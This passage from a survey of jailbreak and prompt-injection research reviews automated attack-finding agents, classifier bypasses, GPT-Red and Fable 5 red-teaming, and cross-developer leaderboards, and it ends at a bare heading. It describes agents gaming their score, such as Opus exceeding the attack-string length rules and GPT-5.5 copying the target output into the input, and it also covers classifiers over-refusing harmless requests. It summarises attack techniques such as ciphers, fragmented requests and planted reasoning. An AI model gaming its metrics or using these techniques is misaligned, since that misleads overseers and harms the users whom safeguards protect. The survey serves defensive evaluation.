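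Cost is unlikely to add much to the delay. AISI estimated that one long simulated network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far as the others. Built-in refusals caused little trouble either. V4-Pro occasionally refused one of the short tasks, but the testers got past this by repeating the request a few times.

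### What a jailbroken model can still do

A successful jailbreak is less dangerous if it makes the model less capable. Researchers call this loss of ability the jailbreak tax, and it used to reassure defenders. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic measured this tax by applying 28 jailbreaks to harmless biology questions and comparing accuracy with and without them. They tried ten ways of prompting for an answer and kept the best result for each jailbreak.

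When jailbroken, Claude Haiku 4.5, the least capable of the five models, lost an average of 33.1 percent of its normal accuracy. Opus 4.6 with its longest reasoning lost 7.7 percent, and on all five sets of questions it still scored higher than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. Most of the jailbreaks disguised the question with a cipher, and a more capable model can decode the cipher and still answer well. So if a new model halves the ASR but each successful attack gives the attacker much better help, the total harm may not fall.

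The strongest attack in the study, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, automatically searches for text that gets a request past a classifier. It evaded Anthropic's classifiers on 92 to 100 percent of a small set of harmful biology prompts. It reduced the accuracy of Opus 4.6 with its longest reasoning by only about 2 percent, and versions that evaded the classifier better did not reduce accuracy more. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should not count on jailbreaks to make a frontier model less useful to an attacker.

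That advice is sound, but the evidence for it is narrow. All the models came from one company, the questions were harmless, and most of the 28 jailbreaks no longer get past current classifiers. Performance fell more on questions that needed more reasoning, and in a preliminary test on a longer task that the model carried out on its own, the average loss was 40 percent. None of the 28 jailbreaks needed another language model to write it. Earlier work that Zhu and colleagues cite found losses of more than 90 percent on older models from attacks such as PAIR and TAP, which do need one, presumably because rewording a request can change what it asks for. Some of the successes on the capability curve may therefore have given the attacker little useful help, and nobody has yet shown how far that loss shrinks when both the attacker and the target are frontier models.

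## AI systems that invent new attack methods

The fifth premise behind trusting a passed test is that later attackers will not invent methods the testers lacked. The attacking models in the capability experiments wrote their own messages, but most followed procedures that researchers had designed, such as PAIR and TAP. A tester can run the same procedures with the best model available and get a fair idea of what such attackers will achieve. An AI system that devises its own procedure is harder to test for, because even a test that included every method known at the time would omit the new one.

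In practice, the difference between using a known attack method and inventing a new one is a matter of degree. Suppose the publisher of the detective novel has tested its assistant against every spoiler trick on record. A reader who rewords one of these tricks more skillfully is still using a known method, but a reader who finds a trick unlike any of them has invented a new method. Combining two old tricks falls in between, because the publisher could have tested that combination but didn't. Most of the attack methods that AI systems have devised so far are combinations of known ones.

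### An agent that rewrites attack algorithms

In *Claudini*, released in March 2026, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues tried to automate the invention of attacks. They gave a coding agent (a language model that writes and runs software on its own) a library of 33 published attack algorithms and their results. Most of these algorithms are descendants of GCG, the string-optimizing attack from the compute studies. The agent, usually Claude Opus 4.6, wrote algorithms that search for attack strings rather than writing the strings itself. In each round, it read the earlier results, wrote a new algorithm, ran it, and used the score to decide what to try next.

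The score is the loss, a number that falls as the target model becomes more likely to produce the output the attacker wants. Every algorithm in a comparison had the same budget of FLOPs, so any improvement had to come from the method rather than from a longer search. In the compute curves described earlier, the method stays constant.

One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that judges whether a message breaks a safety policy. The agent developed its algorithms on a single harmful request, and the researchers tested them on 40 requests it had not seen. The best earlier algorithm succeeded on 19 of these (47.5 percent). Two independent 100-round runs of the agent produced algorithms that succeeded on 30 (75 percent) and 32 (80 percent). The sample is small, but both runs beat every published method. An earlier abstract of the paper reported lower success rates, 40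 percent for the agent and at most 10 percent for existing methods, but a similar lead of about 30 points.

In another experiment, the agent wrote algorithms to make three small models output ten random tokens, with no harmful requests or defenses involved. The researchers then used these algorithms for prompt injection against the largest version of Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions. An attack succeeded if the model printed one fixed word instead of doing the user's task. The best agent-written algorithms succeeded on all 50 test instructions, while the best published algorithm, after automatic tuning, succeeded on 82 percent.

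The algorithms needed no redesign to defeat Meta-SecAlign, a hardened model from a different family. This result is more important than the model's weakness itself, which Nasr and colleagues' search attack had already shown. But an attacker still has to run the algorithms on the target model, with full access to its parameters.

### Attack programs for models with secret parameters

AutoRISE, a system from April 2026, only needs to send messages and read replies. Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026), in *AUTORISE*, started with a program that writes jailbreak prompts using nine known techniques. In each round, a coding agent edits the program and runs it for five minutes against the target models, and three judge models from different companies assess the replies. The system keeps the edit only if this score rises:

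S = 0.6 × success rate + 0.1 × (diversity + novelty + harm categories covered + targets covered).

A prompt counts as novel here if it differs enough from those of the previous three rounds, so a program can score well on novelty with techniques people have used for years.

Gautam and colleagues tested how much the agent gains from freely rewriting the program. Against GPT-4.1, an agent that could change only numerical settings averaged 46 percent success in the last 13 of 30 rounds. An agent that could also add prompt templates averaged 64 percent, and an unrestricted one averaged 79 percent. But the template-writing agent's best round reached 83 percent, almost the same as the unrestricted agent's 85 percent. Free rewriting seems to have improved the agent's consistency more than its best result.

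The researchers then collected 200 successful prompts from each of two longer runs. The agent developed the standard set against four moderately protected models and the frontier set against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini. The table shows how often these prompts worked, compared with the most successful of eight earlier collections.

| Target | Best earlier collection | Standard set | Frontier set |
|---|---|---|---|
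| GPT-4.1-mini | 37.0% | 88.0% | 43.5% |
| Grok 4 | 28.6% | 21.0% | 44.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 24.6% | 23.0% | 40.5% |
| o4-mini | 11.0% | 3.0% | 26.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.4% | 3.0% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.4% | 3.0% | 8.5% |

Success stayed low on the three best-protected models, even for prompts developed specifically against two of them, so good safety training still stopped most of these attacks. But resending stored prompts is a static test that understates what the agent could do while searching. During the frontier run, the agent found 258 successful prompts for about $75, or 29 cents each. Both runs together cost $116 and took about 15 hours. The requests covered eight broad categories, from hate speech to weapons, so 29 cents is not the price of the most dangerous answers. Still, an attacker who needs only one answer will care more about the price of a success than about the success rate.

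### Breaking published defenses unaided

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues ruled out automating adaptive attacks. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can now do this work. An agent receives the paper and code for an image-classifier defense and must produce altered pictures that defeat it. The benchmark contains 51 defenses in their original research code. The researchers found these by filtering more than 600,000 papers and discarding the many programs that no longer ran. Another 24 defenses come from a self-study course that presents known defenses in simple, readable code.

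In the March 2025 version of *AutoAdvExBench*, the best agent broke 21 percent of the defenses in original code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 13 percent of them but 75 percent of the course exercises. By July, Claude Opus 4 had broken 30 percent of the defenses in original code, and a combination of agents had broken 37 percent of them and 87 percent of the exercises. Nobody appears to have published scores for 2026 models, and the benchmark's public log, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, lists none. The 2025 scores are probably well below what current models can do.

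The early agents mostly had trouble carrying out attacks. When Carlini and colleagues gave an agent the published paper that had already broken a defense, its success rate hardly improved. The hundred rounds of working algorithms in *Claudini* suggest that agents a year later were much better programmers, so messy code is unlikely to protect a weak defense for long.

### How much is recombination and tuning

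*Claudini* traced where each algorithm came from and found no fundamentally new method. Most progress came from combining parts of published algorithms and adjusting their settings. The few new ideas mainly concerned how to restart a search that had stopped improving. The table compares losses on the random-token task, where lower is better.

| Source of the algorithm | Loss on training targets | Loss on unseen targets |
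|---|---|---|
| Best published algorithm | 3.78 | 4.02 |
| The same algorithm, automatically tuned | 1.70 | 2.45 |
| GPT-5.5 agent | 1.06 | 2.10 |
| Kimi K2.6 agent | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 agent | 0.12 | 0.26 |

On unseen targets, tuning alone achieved about 40 percent of the improvement that Opus did, and the rest required changes to the algorithm. Human work was still essential, since when Opus started with only GCG and an internet connection, its best training loss was 2.12, worse than that of the tuned version of the best human design.

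Some apparent progress was also false. Late in one run, Opus began making the attack string longer than the rules allowed and searching random starting points for one that happened to work well. These tricks cut the training loss sharply but did not help on unseen requests. GPT-5.5 found a shortcut that copied the desired output into the input, and the researchers excluded it. Claims that an AI has found a better attack therefore need testing on unseen targets.

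AutoRISE has a similar history. Its starting techniques succeeded only 1 to 2 percent of the time on the frontier targets. Two methods then produced 97 percent of the frontier successes, a cipher against GPT-5.4 and filling the prompt with harmless examples against o4-mini. Gautam and colleagues present both as the agent's discoveries, but the starting program already included encoding tricks and misleading examples. The agent's instructions also listed attack techniques and gave hints about frontier models.

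Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Hacks Agents*, tried to make an AI discover why attacks work. Their system states a hypothesis about a weakness before it writes the attack, and records what evidence would refute it. They tested it against Claude Code and Codex, two commercial coding agents, running three different models. With one attempt per unseen task, its attacks succeeded 47.0 percent of the time on average, compared with 32.8 percent for the best competing automated method. However, the attacks that came with the benchmarks averaged about 37 percent, so the gain over known attacks was about 10 points, not 14. On one of the three benchmarks, the known attacks did slightly better than the new ones.

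The gain also seems to shrink as defenses improve. *AutoDojo* (2026) uses a language model to develop known prompt injections further. With no defense, its attacks succeeded 52.4 percent of the time, compared with 23.1 percent for the best earlier adaptive attack. Against Progent, which restricts what an agent's tools may do, the figures were 7.7 and 5.1 percent. *APEX* (2026), a paper about another defense, reports that AutoDojo's attacks were little more successful than the original ones against DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

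An AI system that only recombines known attacks is still a problem for a developer who tests each one only in its published form. The 33 algorithms in *Claudini* form 528 possible pairs, without counting changes to their settings. But the developer can search the same combinations before release. FAR.AI, a safety research organization, runs this kind of search in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, using a toolkit that splits known jailbreaks into building blocks and reassembles them automatically. The estimated cost to an attacker of finding a universal jailbreak with the toolkit varied more than a hundredfold between models. *Claudini* argues that a claim of robustness is credible only if the defense survives attacks from an AI agent that devises them.

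Fundamentally new kinds of attack would be much harder to prepare for, and their scarcity so far is weak evidence that they will remain rare. *Claudini* suggests that its setup may have held the agent back, because the agent could learn only from complete attack runs and not from small experiments. AI systems have since produced clearly original research in other areas, including proofs that refuted standard hardness assumptions in computer science.

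### An automated method against the best-defended systems

AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, from February 2026, introduced the method that later produced the strongest attack in Zhu and colleagues' study. People invented the method, but running it is fully automated. It found universal jailbreaks for two of the best-defended systems then in use, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. The Constitutional Classifiers had withstood more than 3,700 hours of human red-teaming with only one fully successful attack. Both companies confirmed that they knew of no earlier automated attack that had succeeded under these conditions.

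AISI graded the answers to unseen harmful biology questions by whether they contained specific technical details. The attacks raised the average score against Anthropic's system from 0 to 25.5 percent, and to 68 percent when the testers also used basic prompting to get fuller answers. Against OpenAI's classifier, the average score reached 75.6 percent. Finding the attacks cost about $330 for Anthropic's system and $210 for OpenAI's.

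These prices leave out the cost of developing the method, which took months. Even with AISI's help, a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it. Suppose, for illustration, that development costs $200,000 in salaries. The first attack costs about $200,000, but if the same team develops a hundred attacks, the average falls to about $2,300. An attacker with less than $30,000, the limit in Clymer and colleagues' safety case, could not pay for the development but could easily afford to run a finished tool. A safeguard can therefore be expensive to defeat for years, then become cheap to defeat once someone publishes the method. AISI withheld the code and some details for this reason.

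The prices also apply only if nobody closes the attacker's accounts. AISI used accounts exempt from bans, and the two attacks took about 660,000 and 800,000 queries. If a provider blocked half of the 660,000 queries and closed each account after 100 blocked queries, the attacker would need 3,300 accounts. AISI doubts that better classifiers alone will stop the method and recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many interactions. Both companies have developed specific countermeasures.

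### Developers' own trained attackers

Developers also use AI attackers to find weaknesses before outsiders do. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker trained by reinforcement learning to hijack the company's web-browsing agent. One of the attackers in *The Attacker Moves Second* was also trained by reinforcement learning. OpenAI's attacker tries each injection in a simulator, reads the agent's reasoning and actions, and revises the attack. In one demonstration, a planted email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead of writing the out-of-office reply the user had asked for. The attacker also found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming or in outside reports. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on the discoveries and released it to all users.

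GPT-Red, the attacking model from the capability comparison, came out of the same program. On a copy of the public prompt injection challenge, it succeeded in 84 percent of scenarios, compared with 13 percent for human participants. An early version found a class of attack in which planted text imitates the target model's reasoning, so that the target treats the attacker's instructions as its own conclusions. This may be the best example of an AI discovering a new kind of attack, although imitating a trusted source is an old idea in prompt injection. According to OpenAI's announcement of GPT-Red, such attacks had success rates above 95 percent on GPT-5.1 but below 10 percent on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had trained on GPT-Red's attacks.

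It is less clear how much that training protects against unfamiliar attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct injections, in which the user is the attacker. For indirect injections, which are planted in material the model reads, Wallace and colleagues kept the strongest attacks and some entire types of task out of training. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50 and 89 percent of attacks in these held-out tests, though grading errors account for some of the failures. When GPT-Red made new attacks on it in the challenge scenarios, fewer than 4 percent succeeded. The Go experiments suggest that training a new attacker against the finished model would be a harder test. OpenAI says that further training has repeatedly revealed threats that break existing models, and that more defensive training has then reduced them.

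Understanding why an attack works can make repairs more effective. Mao and colleagues discovered weaknesses and then removed the conditions those weaknesses depended on. This cut attack success on one benchmark by 41 points, 14 more than the best general-purpose defense did.

### Who benefits more

A large developer can see its model's parameters and hidden reasoning, search for attacks before release, and use far more computing power than most attackers. Searching first also helps because independent searches tend to find the same methods. Another research group discovered the imitation-of-reasoning attack at about the same time as OpenAI, and in *Claudini*, Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 separately arrived at the same algorithmic idea. A developer that searches thoroughly will probably find many of the attacks that outsiders with similar tools would find later.

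Attackers can use these methods cheaply. AutoRISE needed no training or special hardware, and all of *Claudini*'s attacks and code are public. Kimi K2.6, which matched Opus 4.6 at writing attack algorithms, is an open-weight model, so no provider can stop people from using it this way. Attackers can also practice on a simulation first. GPT-Red did this with a simulated version of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, then achieved all three of its goals against the real agent, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. An operator who monitors only the live system would see few of the failed attempts that came before.

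Developers who run such attackers themselves and can change their models quickly probably have the advantage. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company routinely retests every jailbreak found in earlier rounds and attacks each new model with its latest internal attackers. Smaller developers cannot match GPT-Red, but they can at least search the known combinations at AutoRISE's price of about a hundred dollars. Outsiders can run the same search at that price, and a developer who tests only with published attacks leaves it to them.

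## How safeguards on deployed frontier models have fared

Most of the experiments so far tested one safeguard at a time or varied one component of attacker strength. Companies that sell access to the most capable models combine several safeguards and keep repairing them, and there are now almost two years of public results on such systems. These results are the best evidence that defenders can make progress against attackers.

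### How layered classifiers work

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented safeguard on a deployed frontier model. They are named after a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content the system should allow and forbid. For chemistry, the list allows explanations of household chemicals and forbids help with purifying restricted ones. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025) had a language model without safety training write examples of allowed and forbidden questions and answers. They then translated the examples, paraphrased them, rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks, and trained two classifiers on the results. To cover a new danger, the developer edits the list and generates new examples.

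The input classifier checks the user's prompt. After each token the model writes, the output classifier estimates the chance that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer mid-sentence. The input classifier also blocks attempts to agree on a code with the model, because an answer in code could look harmless to the output classifier.

A second layer of safeguards helps only if it catches attacks that the first misses. Suppose each of two layers misses 5 percent of attacks. If the misses are independent, only 0.25 percent of attacks get past both, but if both layers miss the same attacks, the second adds nothing. An adaptive attacker looks for inputs that both layers miss, so an estimate that assumes independence understates how often that attacker will succeed.

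### The first system and its public test

In the first large test, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours over two months attacking a prototype safeguard on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They could earn up to $15,000 by getting answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody obtained all ten answers with even half the detail that an unprotected model gives. When Sharma and colleagues required about the same detail, nobody obtained more than six. One apparent universal jailbreak exploited a mistake in the surrounding software, which let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged the answer.

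The prototype refused too many harmless questions for practical use. An improved version cut the success rate of 10,000 automatically generated jailbreak prompts from 86 to 4.4 percent. It raised the refusal rate for ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7 percent.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to get a demonstration version of the system to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four of them got answers to all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak. All four succeeded in the last two days of the seven-day test, so a five-day test would have missed these failures.

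The public was not necessarily better than the original testers. By the rule of three, finding no universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours is consistent with a rate of up to about one per 1,000 hours, and the public found one in 3,700 hours. The two results are therefore compatible, although the systems and questions differed and one person's hour of work is not equivalent to another's. Anthropic also points out that the demonstration made attacks easier, because an automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough and the company did not repair the classifiers during the week.

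### The 2026 successor

Further testing revealed two kinds of attack on this design. One hid a request in fragments spread across harmless text, and the other made the model disguise its answer to look harmless to a classifier that could not see the question. Two such attacks cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a difficult science exam from 74 percent, one to 32 percent and the other to 49 percent, so a successful attacker got a much weaker assistant. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) expected attackers to find versions that weakened the model less.

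Their main repair was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. It made the safeguards 50 percent more expensive to run, so they then split the work into two stages. A cheap first stage checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a better classifier. Because the first stage doesn't refuse anything, it can raise many false alarms without annoying users.

In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple calculation on the guarded model's internal signals as it writes. The probe adds almost no computation and sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to the second stage, where the decision combines the probe's score with the classifier's. The probe and the classifier also agreed less often than two separate classifiers did, so each caught some attacks that the other missed.

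The table compares four systems that Anthropic tested in similar bounty programs. A serious break is an attack that gets the system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| System | Serious breaks | Attempts | Breaks per million attempts | Added compute, first system = 100 | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
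| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The oldest system added about 24 percent to the cost of running the model, while the newest adds less than 1 percent and refuses about 0.05 percent of requests. Robustness seems to have improved even as running costs and refusals fell. However, much of the drop in refusals from the 0.38 percent reported in 2025 came before the new design, since the oldest system in the table already refused only 0.073 percent.

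The newest system's results are weak evidence of improvement on their own. Its testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and found no universal jailbreak and only one serious break. At the oldest system's break rate, they would have found 3.7 serious breaks on average, but would have had about a 12 percent chance of finding one or none. The combined results for the three newer systems are stronger evidence, with 8 serious breaks in almost a million attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the oldest, although the questions and prizes changed between some of the tests. Cunningham and colleagues mention that experts outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system without the probe, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

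### Forty times the expert effort

Anthropic ran those tests on its own product, while the UK AI Security Institute attacks the safeguards of several companies. The institute's results suggest that safeguards have improved, though unevenly. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two systems released six months apart. Finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took an expert 10 minutes on the first system and more than 7 hours on the second, about 40 times as long.

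The two figures measure somewhat different work. The expert only had to find and apply a publicly known weakness to get past the first system's safeguards, but the second system required a new attack. The comparison therefore shows that the second developer had fixed the publicly known weaknesses and that an expert needed about a working day to invent a new attack. A novice would presumably need far longer. The same institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, and the forbidden information they extracted was about as accurate as what a similarly capable model without safeguards would provide. It also cautions that an answer that breaks the rules may still be wrong, or useless to a novice.

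Two systems are also too few to establish a trend. Results depended heavily on the developer and the kind of request, and basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. Davies (2025), one of the institute's researchers, says in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that a biological misuse jailbreak took 5 hours, while one for other harmful content took 10 minutes. Open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

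More capable models were not reliably more robust. In a public competition, a model's score on a science exam explained only about 10 percent of the variation in how often human attackers succeeded. The UK AI Security Institute attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to how much effort developers put into them. If that is right, a developer cannot expect its next model to be more robust just because it is more capable, but the developer can add considerable protection through work that others have already shown to be feasible.

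### Fable 5 from launch to return

The release of Anthropic's Fable 5 was an unusually public test of how much assurance successful red-teaming provides. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's safeguards. Testers then attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model but fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

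Researchers at Amazon found a way around the safeguards almost immediately. Their method got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it* (Kahn, 2026) reported that on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to Fable and Mythos. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees. The company could not reliably check nationality right away, so it shut off both models for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

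On June 26, the government let a group of US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99 percent of cases, and in the remaining cases the answer may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

### What the bypass showed

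Anthropic argued that the bypass was harmless because weaker models could do everything it revealed. In its tests, several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. In its view, the technique only gave access to routine defensive work that the classifiers had been blocking as a precaution.

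The government's reasoning is harder to assess because, according to Anthropic, the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern and officials provided only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. Withdrawing a model over one narrow bypass amounts to demanding guardrails that nobody can break. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to every company would essentially stop all new frontier model releases.

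Officials had some grounds for caution. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable 5 has the same abilities behind its safeguards. Three days after launch, they may have found it hard to tell whether a technique that unlocked a little could be extended to unlock much more. Comparing the output with that of weaker models shows how harmful this bypass was, but not how far a stronger attacker could have developed it. Most of the public evidence also comes from Anthropic, including its report that the government's testing center, CAISI, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

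Outside commentators criticized both the process and the safeguards. CyberScoop reported that Christopher Padilla, a former senior Commerce Department official responsible for export controls, welcomed the end of the restrictions but saw "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking" in the administration's AI policy. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) wrote that safeguards are still not robust, because researchers consistently find ways around them. They added that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one.

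The bypass in the Amazon report was consistent with the pre-launch tests, which had found no universal jailbreak, because the bypass was not universal. Anthropic had also said that narrower jailbreaks would exist. But the government cared about how serious a bypass outsiders would find and how soon, and the episode showed that the tests provided little information about either. No one had agreed in advance on what kind of failure would justify withdrawing the model. Anthropic and several other companies have since begun drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

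The 99 percent figure has a similar limit, because it comes from a static test of how well the new classifier blocks a known technique. The retrained Go programs also held up well against the attacks they had trained on, but then lost to variations of them. Even a technique that gets through only 1 percent of the time can succeed if an attacker keeps retrying it, though Anthropic expects such successes to be of little use.

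### The safety margin and its price

Anthropic defends Fable 5 partly with the safety margin mentioned earlier, which lets a request through only if it looks very clearly safe. This margin is much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

A safety margin can absorb a weak jailbreak. Suppose requests range from 0 for clearly harmless to 100 for clearly dangerous, and real danger begins at 80. The classifier blocks everything that appears to be above 50, which leaves a margin of 30 points. A jailbreak that makes any request look 20 points safer gets a request at 65 through, because it now looks like 45. The classifier still blocks a dangerous request at 85, which looks like 65. The attacker has broken the safeguard, but only for requests within the margin. A jailbreak that made requests look 40 points safer would get the request at 85 through as well.

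Anthropic places all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June inside the margin. This explanation fits the evidence it published, but the margin only raises how good a trick must be before it does harm, and the previous sections suggest that attacks will get better.

The margin also affects honest users, because the classifier in the example refuses all requests that fall between 50 and 80. In its launch announcement, Anthropic acknowledged that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal". According to The Decoder, users had complained about this even before the new classifier began flagging more harmless coding and debugging requests. The system passes blocked requests to the older Opus 4.8, so users usually get a weaker answer instead of none. Defenders may be particularly affected. CyberScoop expects the restrictions to make Fable 5 even harder to use for defensive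 cybersecurity, which often begins with the same search for vulnerabilities as an attack.

A developer can later reduce false alarms in two ways. It can train a classifier that better distinguishes harmless requests from dangerous ones, which need not help attackers, or it can raise the threshold for intervening and give up some of the safety margin. In August, Anthropic changed Fable 5's biology safeguards so that the system switched to the weaker model about 85 percent less often on biology questions in its tests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) presents the change as a reduction in false alarms, especially on everyday health and educational questions. After a change this large, red-teaming results from June or July no longer describe the biology safeguards in use. Anthropic would have to repeat the red-teaming to know whether the safeguards had become more accurate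 or merely more permissive.

### Comparing developers from outside

A developer that compares its new model only with its predecessor can show progress without showing that the new model is well protected. For FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran the same tests on the flagship models of four companies. They used the toolkit described earlier to assemble 1,500 combinations from 67 building blocks. A program chose 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose the other 500.

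Running every combination on all 360 harmful requests would have cost too much, so the researchers tested them in stages. They first tried each combination on eight requests from each field of harm, then tested those that worked at least half the time on 24 others, and finally ran the remaining combinations on all 72 requests in that field. They counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75 percent of the requests in at least one of the five fields. The table shows the results from July 2026.

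| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |

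Against the two weaker models, the combinations an expert chose worked far more often than random ones. On Grok 4.5, 77 percent of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6 percent of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46 and 2 percent. But the expert mostly succeeded in the same fields as the random search, which suggests that skill helped exploit existing weak points rather than reveal new ones. Neither the expert nor the random search found a universal jailbreak against the two stronger models.

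The $14,000 figure is a lower bound rather than a measured price. Timm and colleagues used the rule of three to estimate the least an attacker using their toolkit would probably have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, if one existed. Their more detailed estimates for single fields give the same lower bound wherever the search found nothing, including biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The figure therefore reflects how far the researchers searched. The true cost for Fable 5 could be slightly above that amount or a thousand times higher, so the figure does not show whether Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would cost more to jailbreak.

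Timm and colleagues also excluded every attack that adapts to the model's replies from the test because of cost, while noting that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust targets. One of these is the AI Security Institute's automated method, which broke earlier safeguards from both Anthropic and OpenAI. FAR.AI therefore describes its standard as a minimum, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says that passing it is "not a certificate of safety". Failing it is still strong evidence of weak safeguards, since the attacks in the test are cheap and other companies already block them.

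Errors in judging the replies probably did not cause the difference between companies. The automatic judges missed 24 percent of the successes that human reviewers identified, so the counts for Grok and Gemini may be too low. The reviewers also checked 200 replies from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, earlier models from the two stronger companies, and confirmed no successes among them.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives a more recent comparison. Gray Swan is a security company that runs public red-teaming competitions and tests models with private sets of jailbreaks. In the tracker's December 2026 figures, single attempts to get help with biological weapons succeeded 2.9 percent of the time on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2 percent on Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For chemical weapons, the rates were 1.4 and 5.7 percent.

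These rates would be consistent with FAR.AI's finding of no universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol even if both results came from the same model. The rates measure how often single attempts succeed, while FAR.AI looked for a technique that works on at least three-quarters of the requests in a field. A 3 percent success rate is much worse than a universal jailbreak for an attacker who needs reliable answers to a long series of questions, but it may not be much worse for one who needs a single answer and can keep trying.

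Gray Swan's competition in November 2026 also shows how unequal attackers are. Its 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8 percent succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.3 percent on the hardest model to 11.4 percent on the easiest. Participants averaged more than 1,200 attempts each, but only 1,179 of them, about a quarter, ever succeeded. If everyone had been equally skilled and persistent, practically all of them would have succeeded at least once. A small red team's results could therefore depend heavily on who is on it.

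### New versions that are easier to break

The best companies have made progress, but not every new release is an improvement. Timm and colleagues compared Grok 4.5 with Grok 4.3. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more, and random search found more on Grok 4.5 overall. The developer seems to have strengthened the safeguards for biology but not for the other fields.

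In Franco's study, discussed earlier, Fable 5.1 was easier to break than Fable 5, although a newer attacking model may explain part of the difference. The study left out the separate classifiers, so its results suggest that the model's trained resistance to attack may have weakened, but they don't show that the whole commercial system became easier to break.

A decline in one layer can matter even if the others hold, because an attacker who gets past the classifiers then faces a more compliant model. It also means developers cannot assume a test result for one version applies to the next. FAR.AI's result for Fable 5 is weak evidence about Fable 5.1, even if most of the safeguards are the same.

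### Robustness or a higher price

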